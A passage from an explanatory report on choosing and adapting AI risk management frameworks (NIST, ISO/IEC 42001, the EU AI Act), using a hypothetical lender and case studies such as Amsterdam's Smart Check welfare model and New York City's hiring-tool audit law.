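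3. For each stage of the system's life, record who signs off work, who may accept a risk, and what conditions the system must meet before it moves on.
4. Rank the framework's subcategories, the individual outcomes it lists, by their importance to each group of readers at each stage.
5. Add worked examples, plan a test of the profile with its users, and decide when to update it.

Most of the adaptation happens in the fourth step. In CSET's example for a system's operator, monitoring the system in production has high priority, while requirements for evaluations involving human subjects have low priority. An operator with limited time can use this ranking to decide where to start.

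The lender may not have to write its profile from scratch. In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as the NIST framework adapted to the operations, regulation and consumer protection duties of financial firms. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of such firms, publishes it. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the law firm Taft, lists federal and state financial regulators among the other participants.

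KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains how a firm uses the framework. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells related services, so its description of the framework is more useful than its praise for it. The firm first completes a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. At the lowest stage, 21 control objectives apply, and at the highest, all 230 do. Each objective falls under a NIST subcategory. For example, NIST's general outcome that an organisation understands its legal requirements becomes an objective to identify the applicable laws, build them into policies and procedures, and verify compliance as the laws change. A companion guide gives five example controls for each objective, along with examples of evidence that they work. This guidance is much closer to practical instructions for staff than NIST's general outcome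 is.

However, the questionnaire classifies the firm, not its individual systems. A lender that uses an in-house model to decide on loans would probably be in the highest stage, where all 230 objectives apply. Its staff would still have to work out which of them matter for a tool that sorts incoming mail. NIST is also revising its framework, so anyone who maintains a profile may have to update it to match new subcategories.

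### Choosing controls under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC's management system standard, *Information technology* (2023), lets an organisation match the level of control to each use of AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's Annex A. Not all the controls are mandatory. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, an organisation chooses how to treat its risks, then checks its choices against Annex A for any necessary control it has left out. It must justify any controls it adds from elsewhere.

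The organisation records the result in a Statement of Applicability. According to a guide by the consultancy ISO 42001 Consultant, this document lists every Annex A control, whether it applies, the reason, and whether the organisation has put it in place. ISACA's *Making the SoA an Information Security Governance Tool* quotes a very similar requirement from the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, so a company certified to that standard will already know the procedure.

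Staff at the hypothetical lender might start with the risk of wrongly refusing applicants and decide to have a person review borderline cases. Annex A includes controls on data, so comparing their choice with it could remind them to check the training data too. They might also decide to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, because this is one of the few ways to learn how many would repay. If Annex A has no such control, they add it and explain why they need it.

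Starting from the risk matters because staff who start from the annex and look for controls to tick off will mostly find the risks its writers had in mind, and might never think of the random sample. The statement also covers the whole management system, so it should mark a control as applicable even if only one of the lender's 60 systems needs it. A reader can't tell from this whether the other 59 need it too.

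### Sorting systems into risk tiers

Risk tiers determine how much assessment each system gets. The AI Act sets its tiers by law, while the NIST framework asks each organisation for a process that determines the necessary level of risk management from its own risk tolerance. Whichever approach the lender uses, the case for tiers is easy to see in hours. Suppose a full assessment takes 80 hours and a screening takes 2, and that screening flags 9 of the 60 systems:

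Full assessment of every system: 60 × 80 = 4,800 hours

Screening, then full assessment of 9: (60 × 2) + (9 × 80) = 840 hours

The first option would occupy about three people for a year. The second saves 3,960 hours, or 82.5%, but only by trusting the screening.

Suppose the screening misses one of the lender's ten high-risk systems and leaves it among the 51 in the low tier. At 50 euros an hour, the tiers save the lender 198,000 euros. If the missed system has a fault as harmful as the scoring model's, it costs customers 120,000 euros a year, and their losses exceed the saving before the end of the second year. This comparison assumes that a full assessment would have caught the fault. The lender keeps the saving while its customers bear the loss, so counting only hours would make the tiers look like a success.

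A miss rate of one in ten may be optimistic. In the earlier invented test, each of the two assessors failed to flag a third of the systems that at least one of them considered high-risk.

The lender can check its screening by choosing low-tier systems at random and assessing them fully. Rechecking 10 of the 51 takes 800 hours, which brings the total to 1,640, still about a third of the hours needed to assess everything. The chance that these 10 include the one missed system is only 10 in 51, or about 20%. If the screening had missed five systems, the chance of finding at least one would be 68%, and with ten missed systems it would be 91%. A random recheck is therefore likely to expose a badly broken screening process but unlikely to find a single mistake. Even if all ten rechecks find nothing, the lender can be 95% confident only that the screening missed fewer than 12 systems.

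A second person could also repeat the screening of all 51 systems in 102 hours, which would catch careless answers. But if the form has no question about whether a system affects customers' access to credit, both people will probably miss the same system, and only a fuller assessment is likely to reveal the missing question. When a recheck finds a missed system, the lender should correct the form and screen every low-tier system again.

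### A company with more than 50 business units

In a large company, local units may interpret the core so differently that it has little effect. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. The researchers came from Stanford and the luxury group LVMH. Each unit had its own data infrastructure and made its own decisions about AI, although the units had developed more than half of their systems jointly with the group.

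The assessment ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The company selected AI systems from some of its units, prioritizing those that were high-risk or frequently used, such as product recommendation and sales forecasting. The team examined each system along nine dimensions, including fairness, privacy and accountability. It began with interviews but later collected written answers first and followed up with interviews, which let more people contribute. It also reviewed policies and project documents. The findings describe what people reported and documented, because the team had no direct access to code or system data and did not measure the models' accuracy or fairness.

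The group had issued a charter of principles that formally applied to every unit, but was still developing a central way to check compliance. Adoption varied widely and depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. Some units included fairness in their model evaluations, while others looked only at performance. The group also supplied tools for explaining models and testing fairness, but teams struggled to connect these tools to the charter. Questions such as "Which RAI [responsible AI] metrics matter for this use case?" often went unanswered.

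Some of the variation was legitimate. Rules on consent and disclosure differ between countries, and a sales forecast doesn't need the same safeguards as a system that targets individual customers. But the group could not easily tell whether a unit had adapted sensibly to local needs or had done nothing.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose the Adaptive RAI Governance (ARGO) framework, which has three layers. First, the organization sets minimum standards, including shared documentation templates, a tool for identifying high-risk uses and defined roles. Second, central teams provide training and technical tools, and collect reports from business units about what does and doesn't work. Third, the business units apply the standards and tools to their own systems, monitor those systems and report incidents. Every unit must follow a few basic practices whatever the risk, such as documenting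 its models and tracking where their data came from.

This design could plausibly solve the problems the study found, but the study does not test whether it does. The charter also applied to everyone on paper, so much depends on how firmly the group enforces the minimum standards. ARGO also combines common risk tiers with local interpretation. A unit in a hurry could place its own system in the low tier, so the group would need to run the random rechecks itself.

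### Why controls do not match one to one

An organisation that follows several frameworks faces a similar problem, because it wants to do the common work once without losing what is specific to each. Many use a crosswalk, a table that matches the items in one framework to those in another. Dhiman compares the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and argues that such tables can mislead, because the three differ in ways that no matching of controls can remove. The main differences he identifies are these:

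| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
| What it governs | AI systems and the companies that supply or use them | Risk management throughout a system's life | The organisation's management system |
| How it treats risk | Categories set in advance, by intended purpose | Risks measured in context | Risks to the organisation and impacts on people and society |
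| Main evidence | Conformity assessment and technical documentation | The organisation's own records | Certificate, Statement of Applicability and audit records |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | None directly | Pressure from customers and the market |

The most serious mistakes are about legal status. If the lender obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it has shown that its management system conforms to the standard, but not that its scoring model meets the AI Act. The European standards body CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026, which may add to the confusion, but being a European standard does not make it a harmonised standard under the Act.

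A company-wide policy on data quality could help the lender satisfy the ISO standard, but Article 10 of the Act concerns the data behind a particular high-risk system, so the lender also needs records for the scoring model itself. Even official crosswalks between frameworks rarely match items one to one. For example, NIST links its outcome on setting the level of risk management to three clauses of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

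The three can also give different results for the same system. The scoring model is high-risk under the Act, but after adding good controls the lender might measure a low remaining risk using the NIST framework. Both results can be correct, and a low measurement does not remove the legal duties. According to Dhiman, the 2026 amendments postponed these duties for systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

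Dhiman proposes a single library of controls in eight subject areas, such as data governance and human oversight. Each control links to the provisions it serves and the evidence for it, and the library records the three verdicts separately. For the scoring model, one bias evaluation could support certification, internal risk management and legal compliance, provided staff check it against each set of requirements. This should reduce duplicate work, but Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme in long-term field studies. A sensible trial would count the hours saved and the legal requirements missed.

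### Signs of a poor balance

Signs of a poor balance often appear in an organisation's own records. If staff have written "not applicable" throughout a framework, it is probably too general or was meant for someone else. The number of exclusions is weak evidence by itself, since a company that buys all its AI systems can reasonably exclude many controls on development. The reasons given are more informative, because if the same sentence justifies 20 exclusions, probably nobody considered them separately.

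Units can write their own versions of a framework without harm if they add methods to a common core. Problems arise when two units put the same kind of system in different risk tiers, or when head office cannot count the company's high-risk systems because each unit defines "high-risk" differently. An assessor can test for this by giving two units the same description of a system and comparing what each would require.

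A third warning sign is that nearly everything lands in the lowest tier. Most systems may belong there, as 50 of the lender's 60 do in the example. But if the lender's screening had put all 60 there, it would have missed the credit-scoring model, which the AI Act lists as high-risk. A quick test of any screening form is to try it on systems already known to be high-risk, and the lender should do this before using the form on the rest.

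## Representation of risks and of the people affected

On representation, Hohma and colleagues want a framework to cover every kind of risk and to draw on the people concerned. Without that coverage, the hypothetical lender's staff could screen all 60 systems carefully and still never ask whether fraudsters can fool the scoring model with forged payslips. An organisation can check its coverage against a published list of risks in a day or two. Establishing whether affected people had any influence is harder, because a well-attended consultation can leave a system unchanged.

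### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that Slattery and colleagues extracted from other people's frameworks and taxonomies. Their search produced 17,288 documents. They screened 7,945 and stopped when machine-learning software indicated that more screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, and the team accepted 31.

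The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Many of these risks overlap. For example, dozens of documents list some form of privacy risk.

The team classifies each risk by cause and by effect. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The classification by effect has seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, divided into 24 subdomains. The team adapted this classification from an existing taxonomy to fit the risks they had collected.

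Since the 2024 version, the number of risks has more than doubled, while the number of subdomains has grown by one, from 23 to 24. This suggests that most new entries add detail to known kinds of risk. But a team that sorts new material under existing headings will be slow to notice when something doesn't belong there.

In 2024, the average source document covered 34% of the 23 subdomains, or about 8, according to MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Nearly a quarter of the documents covered less than 20%, and the broadest covered 70%. A guide to bias in hiring has no reason to discuss cyberattacks, so low coverage isn't always a fault, but it is a problem when an organisation uses such a guide as its only list of risks. Even in the 2026 version, only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

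### Testing the lender's register

Suppose the hypothetical lender's risk register has 30 entries, which looks thorough. Its staff assign each entry to a subdomain and count the subdomains that have at least one:

| Domain | Subdomains | Subdomains with an entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
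| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 9 | 30 |

The register covers 9 of 24 subdomains, or 37.5%. Adding ten more entries on bias and privacy would make it a third longer without increasing its coverage. It has no entries on fraud or on loan officers who trust the assistant's summaries without reading the documents.

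The lender doesn't need an entry in every subdomain. Suppose its staff review the 15 empty ones, find that 9 of them, such as weapons development, are irrelevant to its business, and write down why. The register then covers 9 of the 15 relevant subdomains, or 60%, and the staff know they need to add entries for the other 6.

This test shows whether someone has considered a kind of risk, but not how well. One vague line on fraud would be enough to mark its subdomain as covered. The headings can also obscure who is harmed. The lender's 200 wrong refusals a year would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", which describes a fault in the model rather than what applicants lose. The repository can also be incomplete, as its creators warned at launch, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*.

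### What developers write down and what goes wrong

A lender that buys its models may find little about their risks in the developer's documentation. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its limits, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for information unanswered. About 2% of all the cards contained substantive information on risk, and much of it was copied from other cards.

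The team used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the risks and sort them into the MIT domains. After removing duplicates, they had 2,863 risks. They compared the developers' concerns with an earlier version of the MIT repository, which represents researchers' concerns, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which is built from media reports.

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and technical failures (37%). These are real problems, and they account for 27% and 24% of the recorded incidents. The sources diverge more in the other five domains:

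| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. Developers have some excuse for missing them, since they often don't know who will use a model or for what. The lender knows both, so it is better placed than its supplier to cover these risks.

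The incident figures are a poor guide to how common each harm is. A deepfake of a politician gets into the news, but an applicant who never learns that she was refused by mistake can't report it. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about researchers' interest in social and economic harm, which develops slowly and is hard to trace to one system. The smaller gaps in the table may also mean little, because GPT-4o's classifications matched the researchers' own in only 84% of a sample of 50, and the comparison counted copied risks each time they appeared. But the difference between 4% and 22% for malicious use is probably too large for classification errors to explain.

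### When a complete list is too long

An assessor who has to consider every known risk may assess none of them well. At five minutes each, all 1,725 entries would take 144 hours per system, but the lender allows only 80 hours for a full assessment. Long before the end of such a list, people will start writing "not applicable" without considering the entries.

The usual reply is to screen first and assess in depth afterwards. Asking one question for each of the 24 subdomains, at five minutes each, takes two hours, the same time the lender already spends on screening a system. Staff then use the detailed entries only for the subdomains they flagged. They should record the reason for each "no" so that a colleague can challenge it. This works if the person screening understands the headings. A loan officer may not realise that "overreliance and unsafe use" includes her own habit of approving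 whatever the assistant recommends, so each question needs an example from lending.

Naming a risk is also only the start of assessing it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) criticizes almost all of the 74 taxonomies for stopping at the list. To show what should follow, it uses published results from tests of whether an early version of GPT-4 reveals email addresses that a user has entered. The model revealed none when simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three. A register entry reading "the assistant may leak personal data" would be equally true of a model that leaked 1%. Eticas has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells audits and keeps most of its severity thresholds private, but the example supports the argument.

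### Whom to ask, when, and with what power

A list compiled by specialists cannot show which harms matter most to the people who would suffer them. An organisation that wants to consult them has to decide whom to invite, at what stage, and how much power to give them.

Experts are the easiest to find. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises the city on algorithms, consists of academic specialists. They can recognise a badly designed test but may know little about living on benefits, which a panel of affected people knows more about. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, points out that panel members can develop a deeper understanding of a complex issue and follow a long project from start to finish.

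A panel may be too small to include the people a system fails. Suppose a system fails for 2% of applicants, perhaps because they have an unusual type of income. A panel of 15 randomly chosen applicants has only a 26% chance of including any of them. A survey of 150 would have a 95% chance, but would allow much less discussion. The lender could use a survey to find problems and a panel to discuss them. It should also invite debt advisers, who hear from many refused applicants.

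The earlier people are consulted, the more of a system they can change. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* describes a route planner for people with limited mobility. The city wants to involve the planner's future users from design through evaluation. People consulted that early can influence what the system is for. Once the developers have chosen the data and trained the model, participants can usually change only details, and after launch they can do little more than report harm.

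People invited to comment have the least power, since the organisation may read their comments and do nothing. A formal advisory body can at least put its conditions on record. KDE (2025), a sounding board in the Dutch city of Amersfoort, advised that an AI tool for use with clients could go ahead if the city took the board's concerns into account. The board asked whether the tool would work for clients with a speech impairment or a strong accent, and how it would affect them if it didn't. A client whose voice the tool can't process may feel that she has failed, which a technical team could easily overlook.

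A veto would give participants the most power, but giving one to a small, unelected panel is hard to justify. The panel might also block a system that treats people better than the current procedure does. The lender could reasonably compromise by letting its panel delay a launch until a named director has answered the panel's objections in writing.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select benefit applications for investigation. Caseworkers were then choosing the applications themselves, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, so a mistaken selection harms the applicant. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes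 Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, reconstructs what happened.

The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, and limited it to 15 characteristics, leaving out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. It tested the model for bias and also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee had to confirm each of the model's selections, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

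The Participation Council, which had up to 15 members and included benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in late 2021. After three meetings, it advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to using characteristics such as year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms. It also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables, then continued with the plan.

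The model's mistakes fell on different groups at different stages, as the Pulitzer Center article and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show:

| Who or what made the selection | Groups wrongly selected more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, tested on past applications | Men, non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
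| Corrected model, tested on past applications | Men, with little difference left by nationality |
| Corrected model, used on live applications in 2023 | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

To correct the first model, the data scientists changed the weight it gave to past cases involving Western and non-Western nationals. This worked on past applications but not in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 new ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly selected parents more often, and that the correction had made this worse. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. It could have thought to, because a scoring system it had used earlier treated parenthood as a risk factor.

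The results also depend on what counts as fair. The first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and against Dutch applicants by another. It wrongly selected 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, but among the people it selected, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had done nothing to justify an investigation. The city used the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it is a value judgement, and welfare recipients are at least as well qualified to make it as data scientists.

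The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. Open Research Amsterdam reports that, in the final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful selections, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found instead that investigations increased and that the model was barely better at finding applications with real problems. It adds that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

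The city may be right that the bias result was inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly selected 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative gap of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. But a pilot too small to reliably detect such a gap can't show that the model is fair.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte. Amsterdam returned to selection by caseworkers, which its own tests had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

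### Whether the process failed

Critics can point out that the Participation Council told the city to stop 20 months before it did. The city then spent more money, used the model on real applicants, and ended up with the old procedure and its known bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Amsterdam followed all the usual advice on responsible AI and the system still failed.

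Others can reasonably call this a success. The city set conditions, tested the model against them, and stopped when it could not show that the model met them. It also gave journalists the model and ran their tests for them on data it could not legally share. Many organisations would have launched the corrected model without a pilot and never discovered the new bias.

The testing worked, but the consultation had much less effect. The council's advice improved the choice of variables, but its main objection was that the whole approach was disproportionate, which no bias test could resolve. If the pilot had shown equal error rates, the city would probably have continued against the council's advice. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the project. He may be right, but then someone with the authority to cancel the project should have settled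 the objection before the model was built. Elected city councillors could have done this, but they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

The council's objection also doesn't show that the old procedure was better. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, said the council had always considered that procedure discriminatory too. A fuller consultation would have let recipients suggest improvements to the caseworkers' selection as well as comment on the model.

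### Who writes the frameworks

Participation matters for published frameworks too, because an organisation that adopts one also adopts its writers' view of which harms count. The participants in the first Munich workshop came from universities and companies, so people affected by AI decisions had little part in shaping even the representation criterion. Financial institutions helped develop the US framework for their sector, so a lender can expect it to cover lenders' problems well but should check separately whether it covers borrowers' problems.

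Serving on the committees that write Europe's AI standards takes expertise and a lot of time. A company that needs to certify a product has a stronger reason to take part than a charity that helps people in debt, and usually more money to do so. An assessor can ask the national standards body which organisations the committee members work for. If nearly all of them work for suppliers or consultancies, the standard may still be good, but the assessor should look closely at its exemptions and at how it defines acceptable risk.

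### Signs of token participation

The clearest sign that the people affected are poorly represented is that the organisation consults them after it has made the important decisions. In Nijmegen, *(ongevraagd) advies ‘Doe Je Mee’-project* (2022), a letter from the city's council of benefit clients (the Cliëntenraad Participatiewet), records that the project was already running when the council first heard of it. The title describes the advice as unsolicited, which is another bad sign, since the city should have asked for it.

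Consultation may also be token if people can discuss the details of a system but not whether it should exist. Counting accepted suggestions can hide this. If the lender accepts nine changes to the wording of its refusal letter and rejects a request to stop scoring people by postcode, it can report that it adopted 90% of the panel's suggestions.

A third sign is that nobody has recorded what changed. Amsterdam published an account of the council's advice and its effect on the model. But the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment and better selection among its advantages. It omits the council's advice to stop and the results of the pilot.

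A useful record is short. For each objection, the lender would write down who raised it, who answered it, what changed as a result and, if nothing did, why not. An assessor can then ask a few panel members what their advice changed and compare their answers with the record.

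## Transparency to staff and to outsiders

A record of a panel's objections is useful only to people who can find and understand it, and the same is true of the framework as a whole. Transparency can mean that staff understand what the framework requires of them, that outsiders can see how the organisation applied it, or that someone can explain why the AI system produced a particular result.

The Munich criterion mainly concerns staff, and an organisation could meet it without publishing anything. Refused applicants, customers and regulators would then have only the organisation's word that anyone followed the framework, so a person judging it should also ask what outsiders can check.

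What a framework can reasonably require depends on how well people can explain the model. If the hypothetical lender's framework tells loan officers to correct wrong refusals, they need some idea of why a loan was refused. If those reasons aren't available from the model, the framework should tell them what to check instead, such as payslips and repayment history. An explainable model can still produce unfair results, as Amsterdam's did.

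### Clear instructions that staff ignored

Clear instructions had almost no effect at the technology company studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025). RAI stands for responsible AI. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, observed the company for about 22 hours between April and November 2023, attending governance and project meetings and watching a governance specialist work through the governance process with a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists.

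The governance team did most of what a manual would advise, including writing templates with step-by-step instructions, training and coaching teams, and answering their questions. Yet one data scientist completed only the part of a template on data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made them mandatory. Another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked what concerns a project might raise, one data scientist immediately answered that there were none.

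Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Staff had heard so much about racial and gender bias that they saw nothing to consider in a project that didn't involve race or gender, and they overlooked risks such as privacy violations. This is a conjecture based on one company. The researchers could take notes there but not record, and they saw little of the staff's everyday work outside meetings.

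### An experiment with stories of harm

The team then tested whether stories could make people take the exercise more seriously. They advertised the study as research on evaluating machine learning, because a study of responsible AI would mostly attract enthusiasts. They analysed results from 29 practitioners, who each examined one of their own projects for possible harms, using two fairness goals from Microsoft's impact assessment template. Everyone worked on one goal without stories. For the other, the software showed each person two stories of harm, choosing at random between an ordinary pair and a specially designed pair.

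A language model wrote both kinds of story from a description of the participant's project. It produced the ordinary ones from a single instruction. The designed ones went through several rounds of rewriting and selection to make them concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs by usage keeps postponing repairs to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, until the lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

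| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Designed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on the second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Participants with designed stories spent twice as long on the second task as those with ordinary ones. The paper's introduction says "10 times more", which seems to compare the average increase in each group's time (11.2 minutes and 0.8 minutes). The gap between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for experience, prior interest and speed on the first task. The type of story made little difference to the five participants who already championed responsible AI.

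More time doesn't necessarily mean better work, because the measured time probably includes reading and participants could ask for extra stories. One spent 31 minutes working through five. The increase in kinds of harm is more informative, but the researchers did not measure how likely or important the added harms were. Because the stories always came second, practice or fatigue could also explain part of the change from the first task. This affects the comparison between stories and no stories much more than the comparison between the two kinds of story.

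The experiment also covered only one session, in which participants thought aloud in front of a researcher. Two months later, the team emailed 25 of them and received nine replies. The six who had read designed stories reported changes such as stricter data checks, while the three who had read ordinary ones reported little or no action. Nine self-reports are too few to show whether the effect lasts.

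For someone choosing a framework, the observations at the company probably matter more than the experiment. They show that people can have clear instructions and plenty of help yet still treat an assessment as paperwork because they see no connection to their own work. The experiment suggests an easy remedy. The lender could begin its assessment form for the assistant with a short case in which a summary leaves out an applicant's second job and the loan officer refuses her. Real cases from the lender's own complaints would be better.

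The software selected the designed stories for severity, and a vivid story doesn't show how likely the harm is. Staff who have read about the trapped employee still have to estimate the probability of harm in their own system. In a separate check of 240 stories, a language model also rated slightly fewer of the designed stories as relevant (89%, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones).

### A usability test with ten people

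Before adopting a framework, the hypothetical lender can test in a day whether its staff can use it. It randomly chooses five loan officers and five engineers who didn't help write the framework. Each person gets one realistic case, the framework in the form they would normally find it, and 20 minutes to work without help.

In the loan officers' case, the assistant's summary of an applicant's finances includes a debt that appears in none of her documents, and a colleague had the same problem that morning. In the engineers' case, the monthly report shows that the scoring model now refuses people with irregular incomes twice as often as before, and the tool for explaining its scores points to no obvious cause. Engineers should have the explanation tool during the test because, as Nahar and colleagues note, earlier research found that such tools can worsen practitioners' understanding.

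Participants write down what they would do, whom they would tell and when they would stop using the system. They also mark the passage that supports each answer. The lender should decide in advance what counts as failure:

- An answer fails if the participant can't find it in time, contradicts the document, or names a person who has left or a role that nobody holds.
- A correct guess without a supporting passage also fails, because the next person may guess wrong.
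- The framework fails if even one of the ten gets the stopping point wrong, or if two people in the same group fail on either of the other questions.

The rule for stopping is stricter because getting it wrong does more harm. An officer who contacts the wrong manager may lose an hour, but one who keeps relying on false summaries may refuse more people by mistake. If the document doesn't say when to stop, every participant will fail, so the lender will discover the omission with the first one. The test can't show whether the person an officer contacts has the authority to act.

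Testing five people is usually enough to reveal a common problem. If 36 of the 120 loan officers would misread the stopping rule, a random group of five has an 84% chance of including at least one of them. If only 12 would misread it, the chance falls to 42%. Even if all five pass, the lender can be 95% confident only that fewer than 54 of the 120 would fail. If anyone fails, the lender should rewrite the passage and test it on new people, since the first group now knows the answer.

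A pass shows only that people can follow the framework when asked. The data scientist who skipped the fairness section could probably have completed it in a test. To find out whether staff follow the framework in their normal work, the lender can compare the dates on its assessment forms with its systems' launch dates. If teams often fill in the forms after launch, they probably regard them as paperwork.

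### New York City's law on hiring tools

Outsiders usually see only what an organisation chooses to publish. New York City tried to change this for software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

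Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 commonly prompts closer scrutiny, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it, although other discrimination laws still apply. The calculation needs only the tool's results, so an employer can publish an audit even if nobody can explain how the model works.

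*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what job seekers could find a few months later. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for information on 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Most of the sample came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it mainly represents professional jobs. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

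These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The law's terms determine which of them would be violations:

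| Possible reason | Violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not as far as the notices are concerned |
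| It published the information where few people would look | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Outsiders cannot tell the seven apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had published something, but could not tell how many should have. They emailed employers, and 26 replied. Two supplied audits that the search had missed, and 23 said the law did not apply to them, which outsiders could not check.

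The published audits were also suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Lawyers may have advised employers not to publish bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, while evidence of bias could support a much larger discrimination claim. The researchers could not prove that employers hid bad results, but doing so would produce this pattern.

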